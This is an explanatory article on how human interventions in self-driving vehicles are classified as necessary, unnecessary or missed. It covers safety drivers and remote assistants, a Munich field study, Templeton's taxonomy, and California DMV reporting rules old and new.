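# Necessary, unnecessary and missed human interventions in autonomous driving: how to tell them apart

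## Who can intervene in a self-driving vehicle, and how

People still monitor many self-driving vehicles, from the driver's seat or from a remote centre, and sometimes intervene. An intervention is any human act that changes what the vehicle does or would have done. Some interventions prevent a crash and others prevent nothing, but a count of interventions does not show which are which. Suppose a safety driver, a trained person who sits at the wheel of a test vehicle and can take control, brakes for a pedestrian for whom the vehicle would have stopped anyway. In another test vehicle, the safety driver fails to brake for a pedestrian, and the vehicle hits them. A log of takeovers includes only the first case, because the second driver never took control from the software. Anyone who judged the vehicles by that log alone would rank the one that hit a pedestrian above the one that would have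 stopped.

### The driving task

A person who takes over from a self-driving vehicle takes over the "dynamic driving task". California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, the 2026 rules of the state's Department of Motor Vehicles, defines this as steering, accelerating and braking, watching the road and responding to what is there, planning manoeuvres, and signalling to others by lights, horn or gesture. The definition excludes choosing the destination and scheduling the trip, so someone at a desk who gives a robotaxi a new destination changes what it does without driving it.

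SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 to 5, according to how person and machine divide the driving task. At Levels 1 and 2, the software assists a human driver, who must supervise it at every moment, even when it controls both steering and speed. From Level 3 upward, an automated driving system (ADS) performs the whole task while it is on. Levels 3 and 4 differ in the fallback, which is who or what responds when something breaks or the vehicle leaves the conditions it was built for, such as certain streets or dry weather. A Level 3 system may hand the task back to a person, who must be ready to take over. A Level 4 system must bring the vehicle to a stable stop, called a minimal risk condition, by itself. A Level 5 system would do the same, with no limits on where or when it drives.

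A takeover means something different at Level 2 than at Level 3 and above. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report on the industry's remote staff by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, points out that the "Full Self-Driving" feature Tesla sells to car owners needs constant human supervision. Braking for a pedestrian feels the same to an owner using that feature as to a safety driver in an ADS test vehicle, but the owner is doing a job that was always the owner's, while the safety driver is taking back a job that the software was doing in full.

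An ADS is still an ADS when a person sits at the wheel. The California DMV classifies a vehicle by what it can do or what its makers designed it to do, whether or not somebody aboard is monitoring it. Older work sometimes classified such vehicles differently. In *Analysis of Autopilot Disengagements Occurring During Autonomous Vehicle Testing*, Lv, Cao and colleagues (2018) classified the Californian test cars of 2014 and 2015 as Level 2 because their drivers had to take over immediately, with no comfortable interval.

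### Safety drivers, remote assistants and remote drivers

A safety driver sees the road directly and can do everything an ordinary driver can. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, which accompanies the new rules, lists three things for the safety driver to monitor: the surroundings, the response of the steering and brakes, and the way the ADS reacts to the surroundings. Ordinary drivers don't have the third task, which requires continually guessing what the ADS is about to do. The safety driver may intervene unprompted or when the ADS requests it.

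A remote assistant, at a screen elsewhere, gives the ADS information or advice while the ADS keeps driving. Seven American companies described the job in letters to Senator Markey in February and March 2026. The trucking company Aurora likened it to the help that dispatchers give human truckers (Interiano, 2026, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*). What assistants can see varies by company. Zoox wrote that its staff see and hear the same things as the ADS and also see the action it intends to take, while Motional's staff get the exterior cameras and sensors but nothing from inside the cabin.

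Motional's letter also gives an example in which a vehicle meets unusual traffic controls at a pickup point, stops, and sends a request with a proposed plan. The agent approves the plan or proposes another, such as two lane changes to get around the blockage. The ADS then checks its surroundings again and moves only if it finds the path safe.

The vehicle usually initiates a request for help. Waymo told the senator that its agents do not monitor cars for signs of trouble. Its staffing is consistent with that, since Waymo (2026) reports about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. People can also initiate an intervention. Tesla's riders can call for help, and Motional's agents can direct a vehicle to a safe stop in limited circumstances. California's definition of a remote assistant includes a person who alerts the ADS that it needs to fall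 back. It is less clear who usually starts sessions at May Mobility, whose letter refers to "the rate at which our RAA [remote assistance agent] team initiates sessions".

Remote assistance would be too slow to help the pedestrian in the opening example. Waymo reports a median one-way delay of 150 milliseconds between a vehicle and its American centres, and 250 milliseconds for those abroad, but the assistant must also read the scene and answer, so the whole exchange takes seconds. The company says it did not design these requests for avoiding collisions in real time. Remote assistants work on slower problems, such as a closed road or a blocked lane. They can also make things worse, as when a Waymo vehicle passed a school bus with its stop sign out after an assistant had supplied wrong information.

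A remote driver steers, brakes or accelerates the vehicle from a distance. Most of the seven companies rule this out. Tesla permits it as a last resort, mainly to move a vehicle out of an awkward position without waiting for a field crew. According to its letter, staff may take direct control only at 2 mph or less, and may then drive at no more than 10 mph. Someone in the car may request this help. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* describes two crashes in Austin under remote driving, and in one of them the safety monitor aboard (Tesla's term for its safety driver) had requested assistance. Waymo says that it has never used remote driving, but it has a tool that comes close to it. Specially trained staff can prompt a stopped car to creep off a fast road at 2 mph with the steering at fixed angles. By February 2026, nobody had used the tool outside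 training.

The safety engineer Phil Koopman thinks the industry overstates the distinction between remote driving and remote assistance. He writes that "All Robotaxis Have Remote Drivers", and argues in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* (Koopman, 2026) that we should judge whether the vehicle and its remote staff together are acceptably safe. That seems right about responsibility, since bad advice can lead to a bad manoeuvre even when the ADS is driving. But the distinction still matters for reading records. A remote driver performs the driving task in place of the ADS, while a remote assistant leaves the ADS driving, so even advice that changes the vehicle's path produces no disengagement (the end of automated mode). The companies don't supply the missing figures either, as all seven declined to tell the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey how often their remote staff step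 in.

### A takeover from start to finish

Suppose a test vehicle is doing 30 mph, about 13.4 metres a second, when a pedestrian steps off the kerb 40 metres ahead.

1. The safety driver notices the pedestrian, and notices too that the vehicle has not yet slowed.
2. The driver decides whether to trust it.
3. The driver acts, usually by pressing the brake, though a turn of the wheel or a button may serve as well. Assume that these three steps take 1.5 seconds in all, during which the vehicle covers 20 metres.
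4. Automated mode ends. The ADS gives up the driving task and the person has it.
5. The vehicle responds. At a firm deceleration of 7 metres per second squared it needs v²/2a, or roughly 13 metres, to stop. It comes to rest about 7 metres short of the pedestrian.

The numbers in this example are invented, but with any plausible numbers the driver has to start reacting before the ADS has to brake. An ADS that has seen the pedestrian and reacts almost instantly could start braking 13 metres away and still stop in time, while the driver has to start reacting at least 33 metres away. A driver who waits until the ADS can no longer stop in time is therefore also too late. A well-tuned vehicle slows much earlier than 13 metres, so a good safety driver treats the absence of early slowing as a cue to intervene. The cue doesn't prove that the ADS would have failed to stop, and once the driver brakes,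 nobody can observe what the ADS would have done, so engineers have to reconstruct it.

When the ADS requests the takeover, the alert comes first, and the cause may be a fault inside the vehicle, such as a failed sensor, with nothing dangerous on the road. Lv and colleagues call these disengagements passive and those that drivers start active. Their active cases range from a car that failed to slow for a stopped vehicle to a driver who wanted to give a cyclist extra room. For the company with by far the most test miles, system-requested takeovers fell from one per 1,026 miles at the end of 2014 to one per 5,749 a year later. Driver-started takeovers fell more slowly, from one per 3,398 miles to one per 6,878. Lv and colleagues attribute the slower fall to harder software problems that arise in complicated traffic. They may be right, but this count also depends on how readily drivers step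 in, and it would stay high if they remained cautious while the software improved.

Many disengagements are routine. The safety driver takes the wheel because a shift has ended, the vehicle needs charging or the test route has run out, not because of danger or doubt. Counting these would obscure the other disengagements. California's earlier reporting rule, as Lv and colleagues read it, excluded them, though regulators have drawn the boundary differently over time. Knowing who started a takeover is not enough to tell whether it was routine. An ADS may request a handover at the edge of its mapped area when nothing has gone wrong, and a driver who grabs the wheel unprompted may have prevented a death. Whether an intervention was necessary has to be judged separately from who started it and whether it was routine.

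A driverless vehicle has no one at the wheel to ask for help, so when it cannot go on, it slows or stops somewhere safe and contacts a remote assistant. If that fails, the company may send a field crew.

### Where safety drivers remain in late 2026

California requires companies to test self-driving vehicles with a safety driver aboard, then without one, before they can apply to run a commercial service. Mishra (2026) reported for Reuters that companies must complete 50,000 miles with light vehicles or 500,000 with heavy ones at each testing stage. Companies drove more than 9 million test miles in the year to November 2025, according to the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026).

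The Lucid robotaxis that Uber plans to offer, with software from Nuro, are partway through those stages. Nuro ran them with a safety operator in the driver's seat from December 2025, according to *Uber, Nuro and Lucid Pull the Safety Driver From Their Bay Area Robotaxis* (Faisal, 2026), and received a permit for driverless testing in May. On 24 November, the companies announced the first tests with nobody at the wheel (Moon, 2026, *Uber and Lucid start testing fully driverless rides for their robotaxis*). Paid rides will not start until early 2027.

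Tesla's service in the San Francisco Bay Area still has a person at the wheel. Kothari, in *The Tesla Cybercab Is Now Available In Dallas*, describes these people as supervising the vehicles. UA.News, in *Tesla launches robotaxi service in San Antonio*, reports that they drive them and that Tesla lacks the California permits for driverless passenger service. The distinction matters because, if the cars run on driver assistance, the person is the driver throughout, and touching the brake does not disengage an ADS, just as it would not in a private car.

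Tesla took the safety operators out of its Austin robotaxis in January 2026, and its Model Y robotaxis in Dallas have run around the clock with the driver's seat empty since 11 November, according to Teslarati's *Tesla’s Cybercab fleet just had its biggest day ever* (2026). The company did not specify at its San Antonio launch whether operators would be aboard. Waymo carries passengers without safety drivers in several Texan cities and elsewhere, but not currently on freeways. It suspended freeway trips in all its American markets in November after the California DMV barred it from the state's freeways because vehicles had entered active construction zones, according to Asianet Newsable's *Zero To Sixty*.

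Motional began driverless paid rides in Las Vegas on 2 December, with about 24 vehicles. dpa-AFX's *Uber, Motional Debut Driverless Robotaxi Rides In Las Vegas* (2026) confirms that no safety operator sits behind the wheel. The million-plus self-driving miles the company has logged in the city include miles with human monitors aboard, as BOL News' *Hyundai-backed Motional launches its first driverless Uber robotaxi service in Las Vegas* notes. In China, Xpeng's passenger rides now have no driver in the front seat, eight months after the service started with a safety operator. Global Times' *Chinese companies make new progress in driverless taxi development* quotes Xpeng's chief executive calling this a step toward fully driverless operation, which suggests that the company does not yet claim to have achieved it. Baidu's Apollo Go already offers fully driverless rides in Dubai.

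Some of the newest vehicles have no place for a safety driver. Tesla's two-seat Cybercab, in service in Austin and Dallas, has no steering wheel or pedals. According to CBS News' *Zoox brings robotaxis to Atlanta, with public rides still to come*, Zoox's four-passenger vehicle has no steering wheel or driver's seat, and it carries the public in Las Vegas and San Francisco but, for now, only employees and their family and friends in Atlanta. Nobody inside either vehicle can take over the driving, so any human help with it has to come from outside.

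## How interventions are classified

Each case is classified afterwards by whether the vehicle needed help and whether the person who could intervene did so, wherever that person was sitting. This gives four possibilities.

| | The person stepped in | The person did not step in |
|---|---|---|
| **The vehicle needed help** | Necessary intervention | Missed intervention |
| **The vehicle did not need help** | Unnecessary intervention | Correct restraint |

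Engineers classify automatic emergency braking in the same way, although in this case the human drives and the machine intervenes. Betschinske and Peters (2025), in *Improving AEBS Validation Through Objective Intervention Classification Leveraging the Prediction Divergence Principle*, use the standard statistical names. Necessary braking is a true positive, and unnecessary braking is a false positive. Failing to brake when braking is necessary is a false negative, and not braking when it is unnecessary is a true negative.

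When a safety driver watches the vehicle approach a crossing, sees it slow down and correctly does nothing, there is no event to log. Most of an ordinary drive consists of such moments, and it is hard to judge a driver from a log that omits them. A log with six unnecessary interventions could belong to a jumpy driver who took over needlessly in six out of ten worrying moments, or to a remarkably calm one who did so in six out of a thousand.

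A failure to step in is a missed intervention only if the person had time to act. In the earlier example of a vehicle at 30 mph, the safety driver needed 33 metres to react and stop, and the ADS needed only 13. If the pedestrian steps out 25 metres ahead and the ADS does not brake, no safety driver could stop the vehicle in time, so the failure is the ADS's alone.

### Late, ineffective and harmful interventions

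The table has no category for an intervention that was made but did not work. If the driver in the same example starts reacting 30 metres from the pedestrian instead of 33, less than a quarter of a second later, the vehicle hits the pedestrian at about 14 mph. This intervention counts as missed because it did not prevent the collision. But it also roughly halved the impact speed, which may matter a great deal to the pedestrian, and recording it only as "missed" leaves out this reduction.

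An ineffective intervention is made in time but does not change the outcome, as when a driver brakes promptly but a car running a red light still hits the vehicle. It can be hard to distinguish from a late intervention. *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (2021), a study of the order of events in crashes in California, found that a collision immediately followed 68% of the disengagements in its data. The data came only from crashes, so every takeover in them had failed to prevent one. The figure does not show whether a given driver acted too late, acted in time to no effect, or caused the collision by taking over.

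In 2018, a Waymo test driver in Mountain View, California, may have caused a collision that the automated driving system (ADS) would have avoided. According to Waymo's collision report (2018), the vehicle was driving itself at about 21 mph when a car on its left began to move into its lane to get around a box truck. The test driver took control "out of an abundance of caution" and moved right, colliding with a motorcyclist who had just entered that lane to overtake at about 28 mph. The motorcyclist reported injuries. In *The very human challenge of safe driving* (2018), Waymo's chief executive wrote that, in a simulation, the ADS slowed down, shifted slightly within its lane and avoided a collision. If that is right, the intervention was both unnecessary and harmful. However, this is the company's account of its own software, and the post gives only the result of the simulation.

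A harmful intervention can also be necessary. UA.News' *Five Tesla crashes recorded in the US during remote control* reports that Electrek, a news site that covers electric vehicles, has counted five crashes in which a remote driver had taken control of a Tesla robotaxi. In August 2026, one car touched a parked SUV in Dallas at about 0.4 mph and another touched a dumpster in Austin at about 1 mph. Electrek (2026) had found the same pattern in the three earlier crashes, in which the ADS got stuck and a person took over remotely and crashed the car. These interventions may well have been necessary to free the cars, even though they ended in collisions. Whether an intervention counts as necessary therefore depends on which harm is being considered.

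### Which harm, and how soon

Whether an intervention was necessary depends on which harm it was supposed to prevent, usually a collision, a near miss, a traffic violation or a blocked road. Phil Koopman, on his blog Safe Autonomy (2020), imagines a company that reports a takeover only if a simulation shows that the vehicle would otherwise have hit something. A safety driver takes over near a pedestrian, and the simulation shows that the vehicle would have missed the pedestrian by one inch. The company leaves the intervention out as unnecessary because it counts only collisions, but the intervention was necessary if the harm to be prevented includes near misses. Koopman thinks it should count, which seems right because a vehicle that passes within an inch of people is not fit for the road.

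The braking study contains real examples of the same problem. Betschinske and Peters found three meanings of "required" in earlier work. Some researchers ask whether the driver would expect the system to brake, others whether the situation was critical by some measure of risk, and others whether a collision would otherwise have followed. They chose the collision test. They ran a simple emergency-braking program on drone recordings of ordinary traffic and applied the test to the moments when the program would have braked. After they removed events with doubtful data, 204 remained. By the collision test, the braking was correct in 36 of these and false in 168.

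Three people with a background in automotive engineering then reviewed the same 168 events and agreed that the braking was false in all but 15. In each of those 15, at least one reviewer was unsure or disagreed, and the car had passed close to a pedestrian, a cyclist or another road user. The reviewers' doubts were about the definition, under which a close pass does not make braking necessary.

They also had doubts about 21 of the 36 events in which the braking was correct by the collision test. In 18 of these, the driver could have avoided the collision by accelerating a little less or braking very slightly harder. The test assumes an inattentive driver who does neither, which makes sense for emergency braking because it exists for inattentive drivers. But the classification also depends on what one assumes would have happened without the intervention. For a self-driving vehicle, that means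 estimating what the ADS would have done, usually by simulation.

Classifying an intervention also requires a fixed time window. Betschinske and Peters looked at most five seconds ahead, which suits emergency braking but not a robotaxi that has stopped behind a parked van. A remote assistant's advice to go around the van counts as unnecessary over five seconds, because the robotaxi harms nobody in that time, but as necessary over five minutes if a queue of traffic forms behind it.

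Betschinske and Peters assume that other road users would have moved as they did in the recording, whatever the car had done. That is plausible over five seconds, but over a minute other drivers would brake or find another way past, which makes any claim about what would have happened much weaker. It therefore seems best to choose a window just long enough for the harm in question to develop, and to state its length with the verdict.

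### Necessary in hindsight, reasonable at the time

In a second version of Koopman's example, the safety driver takes over because the vehicle looks likely to pass close to the pedestrian and the driver does not want to take the chance. The simulation later shows that the vehicle would have missed the pedestrian by 10 to 20 feet. The intervention was unnecessary, but it was reasonable because the driver could not safely wait for proof that the vehicle would keep its distance. Necessity depends on what would have happened without the intervention, so an unnecessary intervention can still be reasonable given what the driver could see and know at the time.

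An intervention can also be necessary without being reasonable. For example, a safety driver might reach for a dropped phone, knock the wheel and so avoid a cyclist whom neither the driver nor the ADS had noticed. The intervention was necessary, but the driver deserves no credit for it. Betschinske and Peters similarly warn that an emergency braking system may brake for a "ghost object" that isn't there, and that a reviewer may approve the braking because the scene was dangerous for another reason. The braking was right only by luck, since the same fault would also make the system brake on an empty road.

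It often helps to judge the decision to take over separately from what the driver did next. In Mountain View, a car was moving abruptly into the Waymo vehicle's lane, and taking control seems a reasonable response. The driver then changed lanes without having seen the motorcyclist, which could be criticised even if the takeover was justified.

Safety drivers also take over for reasons that have little to do with danger. Kyle Vogt, then chief technology officer of the robotaxi company Cruise, wrote that its drivers sometimes did so as a courtesy to other drivers, according to Jalopnik's *Cruise CTO Says Safety Reporting For Self-Driving Cars Is Broken*. Taking over to let someone out of a side street is reasonable, but it will usually count as unnecessary because it prevents no collision, near miss or violation.

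### The Munich field study

Researchers have often sorted disengagements by cause rather than by whether they were needed. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with ADS* (2024) sorted the disengagements that companies reported in California for 2022 and 2023 into six types of ADS problem, such as perception, prediction and planning, and one category for everything else. Human drivers started 86% of them on average, some purely from caution. Identifying a perception error as the cause of a takeover helps an engineer find the fault, but it does not show whether the error would have led to a crash. *Learning from Disengagements* (2025) sorts takeovers by safety drivers who were supervising a remote driver, using categories such as braking too late for a sign or drifting out of the lane. It includes only situations in which the safety driver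 had to step in, so its categories do not separate necessary takeovers from unnecessary ones.

Seegert, Oefinger and colleagues (2026), in *Disengagement Analysis and Field Tests*, sorted disengagements by both cause and need. The team, from the Technical University of Munich, fitted a Volkswagen van with Autoware, an open-source ADS, and tested it on a suburban route of up to 9.9 km with city streets, rural roads, a stretch of highway and 13 traffic lights. Over four days in September 2025, the van made 26 rides and drove itself for 236 km. On each ride, one person served as safety driver, a second monitored the software, and a remote operator could guide the van or end automated mode. The team counted 30 unplanned disengagements, about one every 8 km. Six rides had none, and no ride had more than three.

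An expert annotator went through the recordings afterwards and put each disengagement into one of five categories.

| Category | Definition |
|---|---|
| Critical safety failure | The person had to act to prevent an imminent collision, a departure from the road or another serious hazard. Without the intervention, an accident was highly probable. |
| Precautionary (recoverable) | The driver reacted to an apparent threat. The ADS really was misbehaving for a time, but the data suggest that it would have recovered by itself. |
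| Regulatory violation | The intervention served only to prevent a breach of traffic rules, with nobody in immediate physical danger. |
| Operational deadlock | The vehicle stopped safely but could not find a way to continue. |
| False positive intervention | The driver acted from discomfort or caution, and the data confirm that the ADS was driving safely and legally. |

Perception errors caused 12 of the 30 disengagements. In eight of these, the ADS lost track of a detected object that was still there. One of these objects was a bus directly ahead, and the van began to accelerate towards it. In the other four disengagements, the ADS read a red light as green or off three times and failed to recognise a green light once.

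Planning errors caused eight more interventions. Six times the van got stuck behind stationary vehicles in its lane, and twice it failed to allow for road users it could not see, such as an oncoming car behind a bus. The link between the software and the van failed three times, twice in the middle of a turn, and the van nearly hit the edge of the road. Once, on the highway, the ADS's estimate of its position drifted by about two metres.

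Seegert and colleagues judged the remaining six interventions unnecessary. Five came as the van approached objects that the ADS had detected, and one at the stop line of a traffic light. The team thinks the safety drivers doubted whether the ADS had detected the objects, and concludes that the drivers trusted the system too little and that it didn't show them enough of what it had detected.

The team calls these drivers over-cautious, but the other results make their caution look reasonable. On the same rides, the ADS eight times lost track of objects it had already detected. A driver approaching a stopped car could not know whether the ADS would keep track of it, while the annotator could tell from the recordings. It seems fairer to call these six interventions unnecessary than to say the drivers intervened too readily.

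The count of six unnecessary interventions also depends on which harms the team chose to count. Three interventions stopped the van from running red lights when nobody was in immediate danger, and eight seem to have ended deadlocks: the six behind standing vehicles, the unrecognised green light, and a failed link while the van was waiting at a light. If only collisions counted as harm, these 11 would be unnecessary too, and the total would be 17 of the 30, plus any precautionary interventions.

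The study has other limits, most of which the team acknowledges. The annotator worked only from recorded data and nobody interviewed the drivers, so the drivers' lack of trust is an inference. The labels are subjective, and with only one annotator, the study can't measure how much another would have disagreed. The braking study gives some idea, since its three reviewers gave the same overall verdict on only 73% of events, though they saw only a bird's-eye replay, with no view from the driver's seat. Thirty events on one route are too few to show how common each category would be elsewhere.

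### Templeton's list

Brad Templeton, who writes about self-driving cars, proposed eight types of intervention in a 2022 post on his blog, 4brad, titled *California Disengagement Reports tell us a little more*. His classification relies on simulation to establish what the vehicle would have done without the intervention.

| Templeton's type | Closest Munich category |
|---|---|
| The vehicle did something dangerous and would have hit something (graded by severity) | Critical safety failure |
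| The vehicle did something dangerous and would have broken a traffic rule without hitting anything | Regulatory violation |
| A software fault ended automated mode, and one of the two outcomes above would have followed | Critical safety failure or regulatory violation |
| The vehicle was too cautious and blocked traffic | Operational deadlock, if it could not continue |
| The vehicle was too cautious but did not block traffic | No good match |
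| The vehicle could not do something, so it didn't | Operational deadlock |
| The safety driver was concerned, but the simulation showed no cause for it | False positive, and perhaps precautionary |
| The safety driver took a break or began a new mission | None, because the study leaves out planned disengagements |

Templeton draws several distinctions that the Munich categories do not. He grades collisions by severity, so a scraped bumper counts for less than a death, while the Munich team puts every imminent collision into one category. He also distinguishes an over-cautious vehicle that blocks traffic from one that inconveniences nobody. The Munich team classifies a van that cannot continue as deadlocked whether or not anyone is waiting behind it.

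The Munich categories distinguish an ADS that misbehaved but would have recovered from one that did nothing wrong. Templeton's list has no separate entry for the first, and some such cases would probably be classed as misplaced concern. That would be a loss, because a vehicle that briefly misbehaves has a fault that someone should fix, even if it would have recovered this time. An earlier list of his, in 4brad's *What do California disengagement reports tell us?*, had an entry for behaviour that was dangerous but would have caused no harm, such as weaving out of an empty lane. It also had one for tricky situations that were another driver's fault, which neither later scheme includes.

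Seegert and colleagues also record the cause of each disengagement separately from its seriousness, while Templeton combines the two. When a vehicle was about to hit something, he puts the takeover under one type if the safety driver started it and under another if a software fault did, so counting the collisions people prevented requires adding the types together. Seegert and colleagues' scheme is better for that count, but Templeton's list is more useful for judging how bad the collisions would have been. He doubts that companies would apply even his own list in the same way unless somebody audited them.

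### Why lists of disengagements omit missed interventions

Templeton's and the Munich team's schemes both start from disengagements, so neither can include a missed intervention. In Koopman's example, a test vehicle runs a red light late at night. The safety driver sees that no one is around and, having been told to keep the disengagement numbers looking good, lets it happen. If a traffic violation counts as harm, this is a missed intervention, but neither scheme covers it because automated mode never ended.

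The same gap affects one of the Munich results. Seegert and colleagues report that the van passed 312 of 316 traffic lights without a disengagement, which they treat as a success rate of 98.7%. If the van had run a red light and the safety driver had not reacted, that light would have counted as a success. There is no sign that this happened, and it may be unlikely with three people monitoring each ride.

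Research that starts from crashes, by contrast, leaves out interventions that prevented one. *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* could include drivers who acted too late or not at all, but it would omit Koopman's red light case, in which nobody was harmed. Finding cases like that requires examining recordings of what the vehicle did over whole drives, including drives on which nobody touched the controls.

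## What official records count and leave out

Companies usually keep recordings of whole drives private, so outsiders depend mostly on what regulators require companies to report. In the United States, the regulators that matter most are the California DMV and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. Until 2026, the DMV collected yearly lists of disengagements from companies that tested vehicles in the state, and it has now replaced them with narrower reports. NHTSA collects crash reports.

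### California's former rule

*Section 227.50* of the California Code of Regulations required a company to report two kinds of disengagement: those that followed a detected failure in the self-driving technology, and those in which safe operation required the test driver to switch off automated mode and "take immediate manual control".

The rule was fairly clear about detected failures, but not about when safe operation "requires" a takeover. In Koopman's example of the vehicle that would have missed a pedestrian by 10 to 20 feet, the takeover was required given what the driver knew, but not given the later simulation. The rule did not specify which standard applied, or whether a near miss or a traffic violation made the operation unsafe. Suppose two companies each have 100 takeovers in a year because something worried the driver, and simulations show that five at each company prevented a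 collision. One company could report 100 disengagements and the other five, and both could defend their reading of the rule.

The annual reports did little to help readers tell two such companies apart. A company had to report each vehicle's monthly test miles. For each disengagement, it also had to give the type of road, the cause in plain language, and whether the technology, the test driver, a remote operator or a passenger initiated the disengagement. It did not have to estimate what would have happened without the takeover.

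Apple's reports show how much a company's interpretation of the reporting rules could affect its figures. In mid-2018, Apple switched from counting every disengagement of its test cars to counting only "important disengagements", roughly those that might otherwise have led to a safety incident or a traffic violation. Its reported rate fell from more than one disengagement per mile to about one important disengagement every 2,000 miles. Software doesn't improve two-thousandfold in a month, so nearly all of the difference must come from the change in counting.

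Apple's new count may well have been more useful, since it came closer to the number of necessary interventions. But Apple alone decided which disengagements were important, and nobody outside the company could check its decisions. Comparing its new figure with that of a company that still reported every time a worried driver took over would have revealed very little about the two companies' software.

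### What replaced it

On 28 April 2026, the California DMV adopted rules that ended disengagement reports, so the last annual reports cover the year to 30 November 2025. Most of the attention went to another change, the lifting of a ban on driverless trucks of over 10,001 pounds (Insurance Journal, *California Adopts Rules Allowing Testing And Deployment of Heavy-Duty AVs*, 2026).

Companies now report each "dynamic driving task performance relevant system failure" that leads a test driver to take over. The California DMV defines such a failure as a malfunction in the automated driving system (ADS) or another vehicle system that prevents the ADS "from reliably performing its portion of the dynamic driving task on a sustained basis". The definition includes situations in which the ADS's performance "is degraded or inhibited".

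Every company with a permit to test with a safety driver must file a monthly report, even if it has no failures to list. The report is due on the 15th of the following month, or on the next business day if the 15th isn't one. The requirement began 120 days after the rules took effect. *USA*, a notice from the German testing company TÜV Rheinland, gives the effective date as 28 April, which puts the start of reporting at 26 August 2026.

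That leaves a gap of almost nine months. The old rule's next report would have covered the year from 1 December 2025, but the DMV repealed the rule before that report was due. A company that applies for a driverless testing permit must still list its system failures over the previous year, so the DMV may still learn about failures from some of the missing months.

The California DMV's new form, the *Dynamic Driving Task Performance Relevant System Failure Reporting Template*, is shorter than the old one. A company enters the permit type, date, time, coordinates and one or more of nine cause codes, such as 1 for a software issue, 4 for weather and 6 for construction. In its instructions, the DMV also asks for a plain-language description, but the form has no separate column for it. The form has no field for whether the takeover was needed or whether the driver or the ADS started it. It also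 covers Level 3 cars already on sale, but makers of privately owned cars can leave out when and where each failure happened.

The new rule is clearly better in one respect, because companies must report these failures "irrespective of the results of simulations" that predict what would have happened. If a malfunction prompts a takeover, a company can no longer leave it out because a simulation showed a miss by one inch, as in Koopman's other example, although the company can still decide that there was no malfunction.

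### The regulator's reasons

The DMV originally planned to keep disengagement reports. According to the California DMV's *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text*, the agency published its draft regulations in April 2025 and held a hearing in San Francisco that June, attended by vehicle makers, consumer and privacy advocates, and local transport agencies. The industry opposed the reports, and the DMV dropped them.

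In its final explanation, the California DMV agrees with the industry that safety drivers often disengage the automated driving system for discretionary or routine reasons that do not indicate a system failure. It concludes that disengagement reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights" and expects the new reports to show real performance problems rather than cautious driving.

The DMV is right that a single total is hard to interpret when it mixes needless takeovers with life-saving ones. But the companies whose vehicles the reports describe asked for the change, and the DMV could have asked them to sort takeovers by type instead of dropping most of them from the reports. The U.S. Department of Transportation also used the old reports to study what causes disengagements, as the first part of a larger effort to identify the limits of current systems.

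The explanation also misdescribes the old rule. The California DMV says companies had to report "any deactivation of autonomous mode, including precautionary or routine interventions", but the California Code of Regulations did not require this. For example, a company did not have to report that a driver took the wheel because a shift had ended, since there was no failure and safe operation did not require the takeover.

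Google read the rule the same way from its first report, which covered takeovers after the software detected a failure and takeovers that drivers started for safety reasons, according to Automotive Fleet. These were the two situations in the definition, and the report had no category for routine takeovers.

The DMV's position is easier to defend for precautionary takeovers. A driver who takes over because the vehicle might pass too close to a cyclist can reasonably claim that safe operation required it, and the federal study found that some reported takeovers were purely cautious. The DMV may have been describing what companies reported rather than what the rule required. Even so, part of its case for abolishing the reports relies on a burden that the old wording did not impose.

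### A bad decision without a malfunction

Suppose a test vehicle is waiting to turn left across traffic. It detects an oncoming car and measures its speed correctly, but wrongly predicts that the car will slow down, and starts to turn. The safety driver brakes and prevents a crash. Every sensor and computer was working, and the software ran as written. The old rule clearly covered this takeover, because safe operation required it. The new rule covers it only if the wrong prediction counts as a malfunction.

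The argument against reporting this case is that nothing malfunctioned in the ordinary sense of failing to work as designed, as when a sensor dies or a computer crashes. Safety engineers also distinguish "functional safety", which concerns hazards from faults, from "safety of the intended function", which concerns hazards from a system that works as designed but isn't good enough. The California DMV requires companies to provide evidence on both, so it knows the difference, and it used "malfunction", the word for a fault, in its definition of a reportable failure. The definition also includes the words "on a sustained basis", but one wrong prediction lasts only a second or two, and the vehicle could have driven on normally afterwards.

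The word "reliably" in the definition supports reporting interventions even when no part has broken. The driving task includes planning manoeuvres and responding to other road users, and an ADS that turns in front of an oncoming car is not doing either reliably. The definition also includes degraded performance, without specifying that a part must have broken. The cause codes on the form include the actions of other road users, traffic conditions and construction, none of which is a vehicle malfunction. And if companies had to report only broken parts, the DMV would have had less reason to rule out simulations as an excuse for not reporting, since simulating what would have happened gives little evidence of whether a sensor had failed.

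The cause codes are weaker evidence than they look, because an outside event can also trigger a real malfunction, as when snow covers a sensor. On balance, the wording supports leaving the left turn out, although reporting it would better serve the DMV's stated aim of capturing safety-critical incidents. A company that left it out could probably defend its decision. That would be much harder if the same vehicle misjudged left turns every week, because the ADS would plainly be unreliable at part of its task. But a company that treats each turn as an isolated bad decision may never report the pattern.

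The rule also reveals little about missed interventions. According to the DMV, the monthly reporting requirement applies only when a test driver takes over in response to a failure. If a sensor fails, the vehicle runs a red light and the driver does nothing, the monthly report need not include it. An application for a driverless permit might have to count it, because the California DMV requires applicants to give the total number of failures in automated mode over the past year and doesn't limit the count to failures where someone took over. The applicant would first have to notice the failure in its own data.

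### Stuck vehicles

Companies that test without a driver aboard have had to file a different monthly report since the same date, on "vehicle immobilizations". An immobilization occurs when a driverless vehicle stops in "an active travel lane" on a public road and cannot continue, and someone has to retrieve it or drive it, at the scene or remotely.

Immobilization reports are more detailed than those on system failures. Among other things, a company must record how many minutes the vehicle stood before a person drove it, what the ADS and remote assistants had tried, and how the vehicle left the lane. It must also report whether the vehicle blocked an emergency vehicle or stood on rail tracks, and whether another of its vehicles was stuck within 50 metres. Under the California DMV's deployment rules, companies that apply to run a commercial service with Level 4 or 5 vehicles must submit a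 year of immobilization reports, and those with Level 3 vehicles must submit a year of system failure reports.

Most remote help still falls outside the definition. If a robotaxi stops behind a parked van for 20 minutes until a remote assistant suggests a way round, the stop doesn't count, because nobody retrieved or drove the vehicle. The form lists "moved by command issued by the remote assistant" as one way a vehicle may have left the lane, but under the definition, advice alone should never lead to a report.

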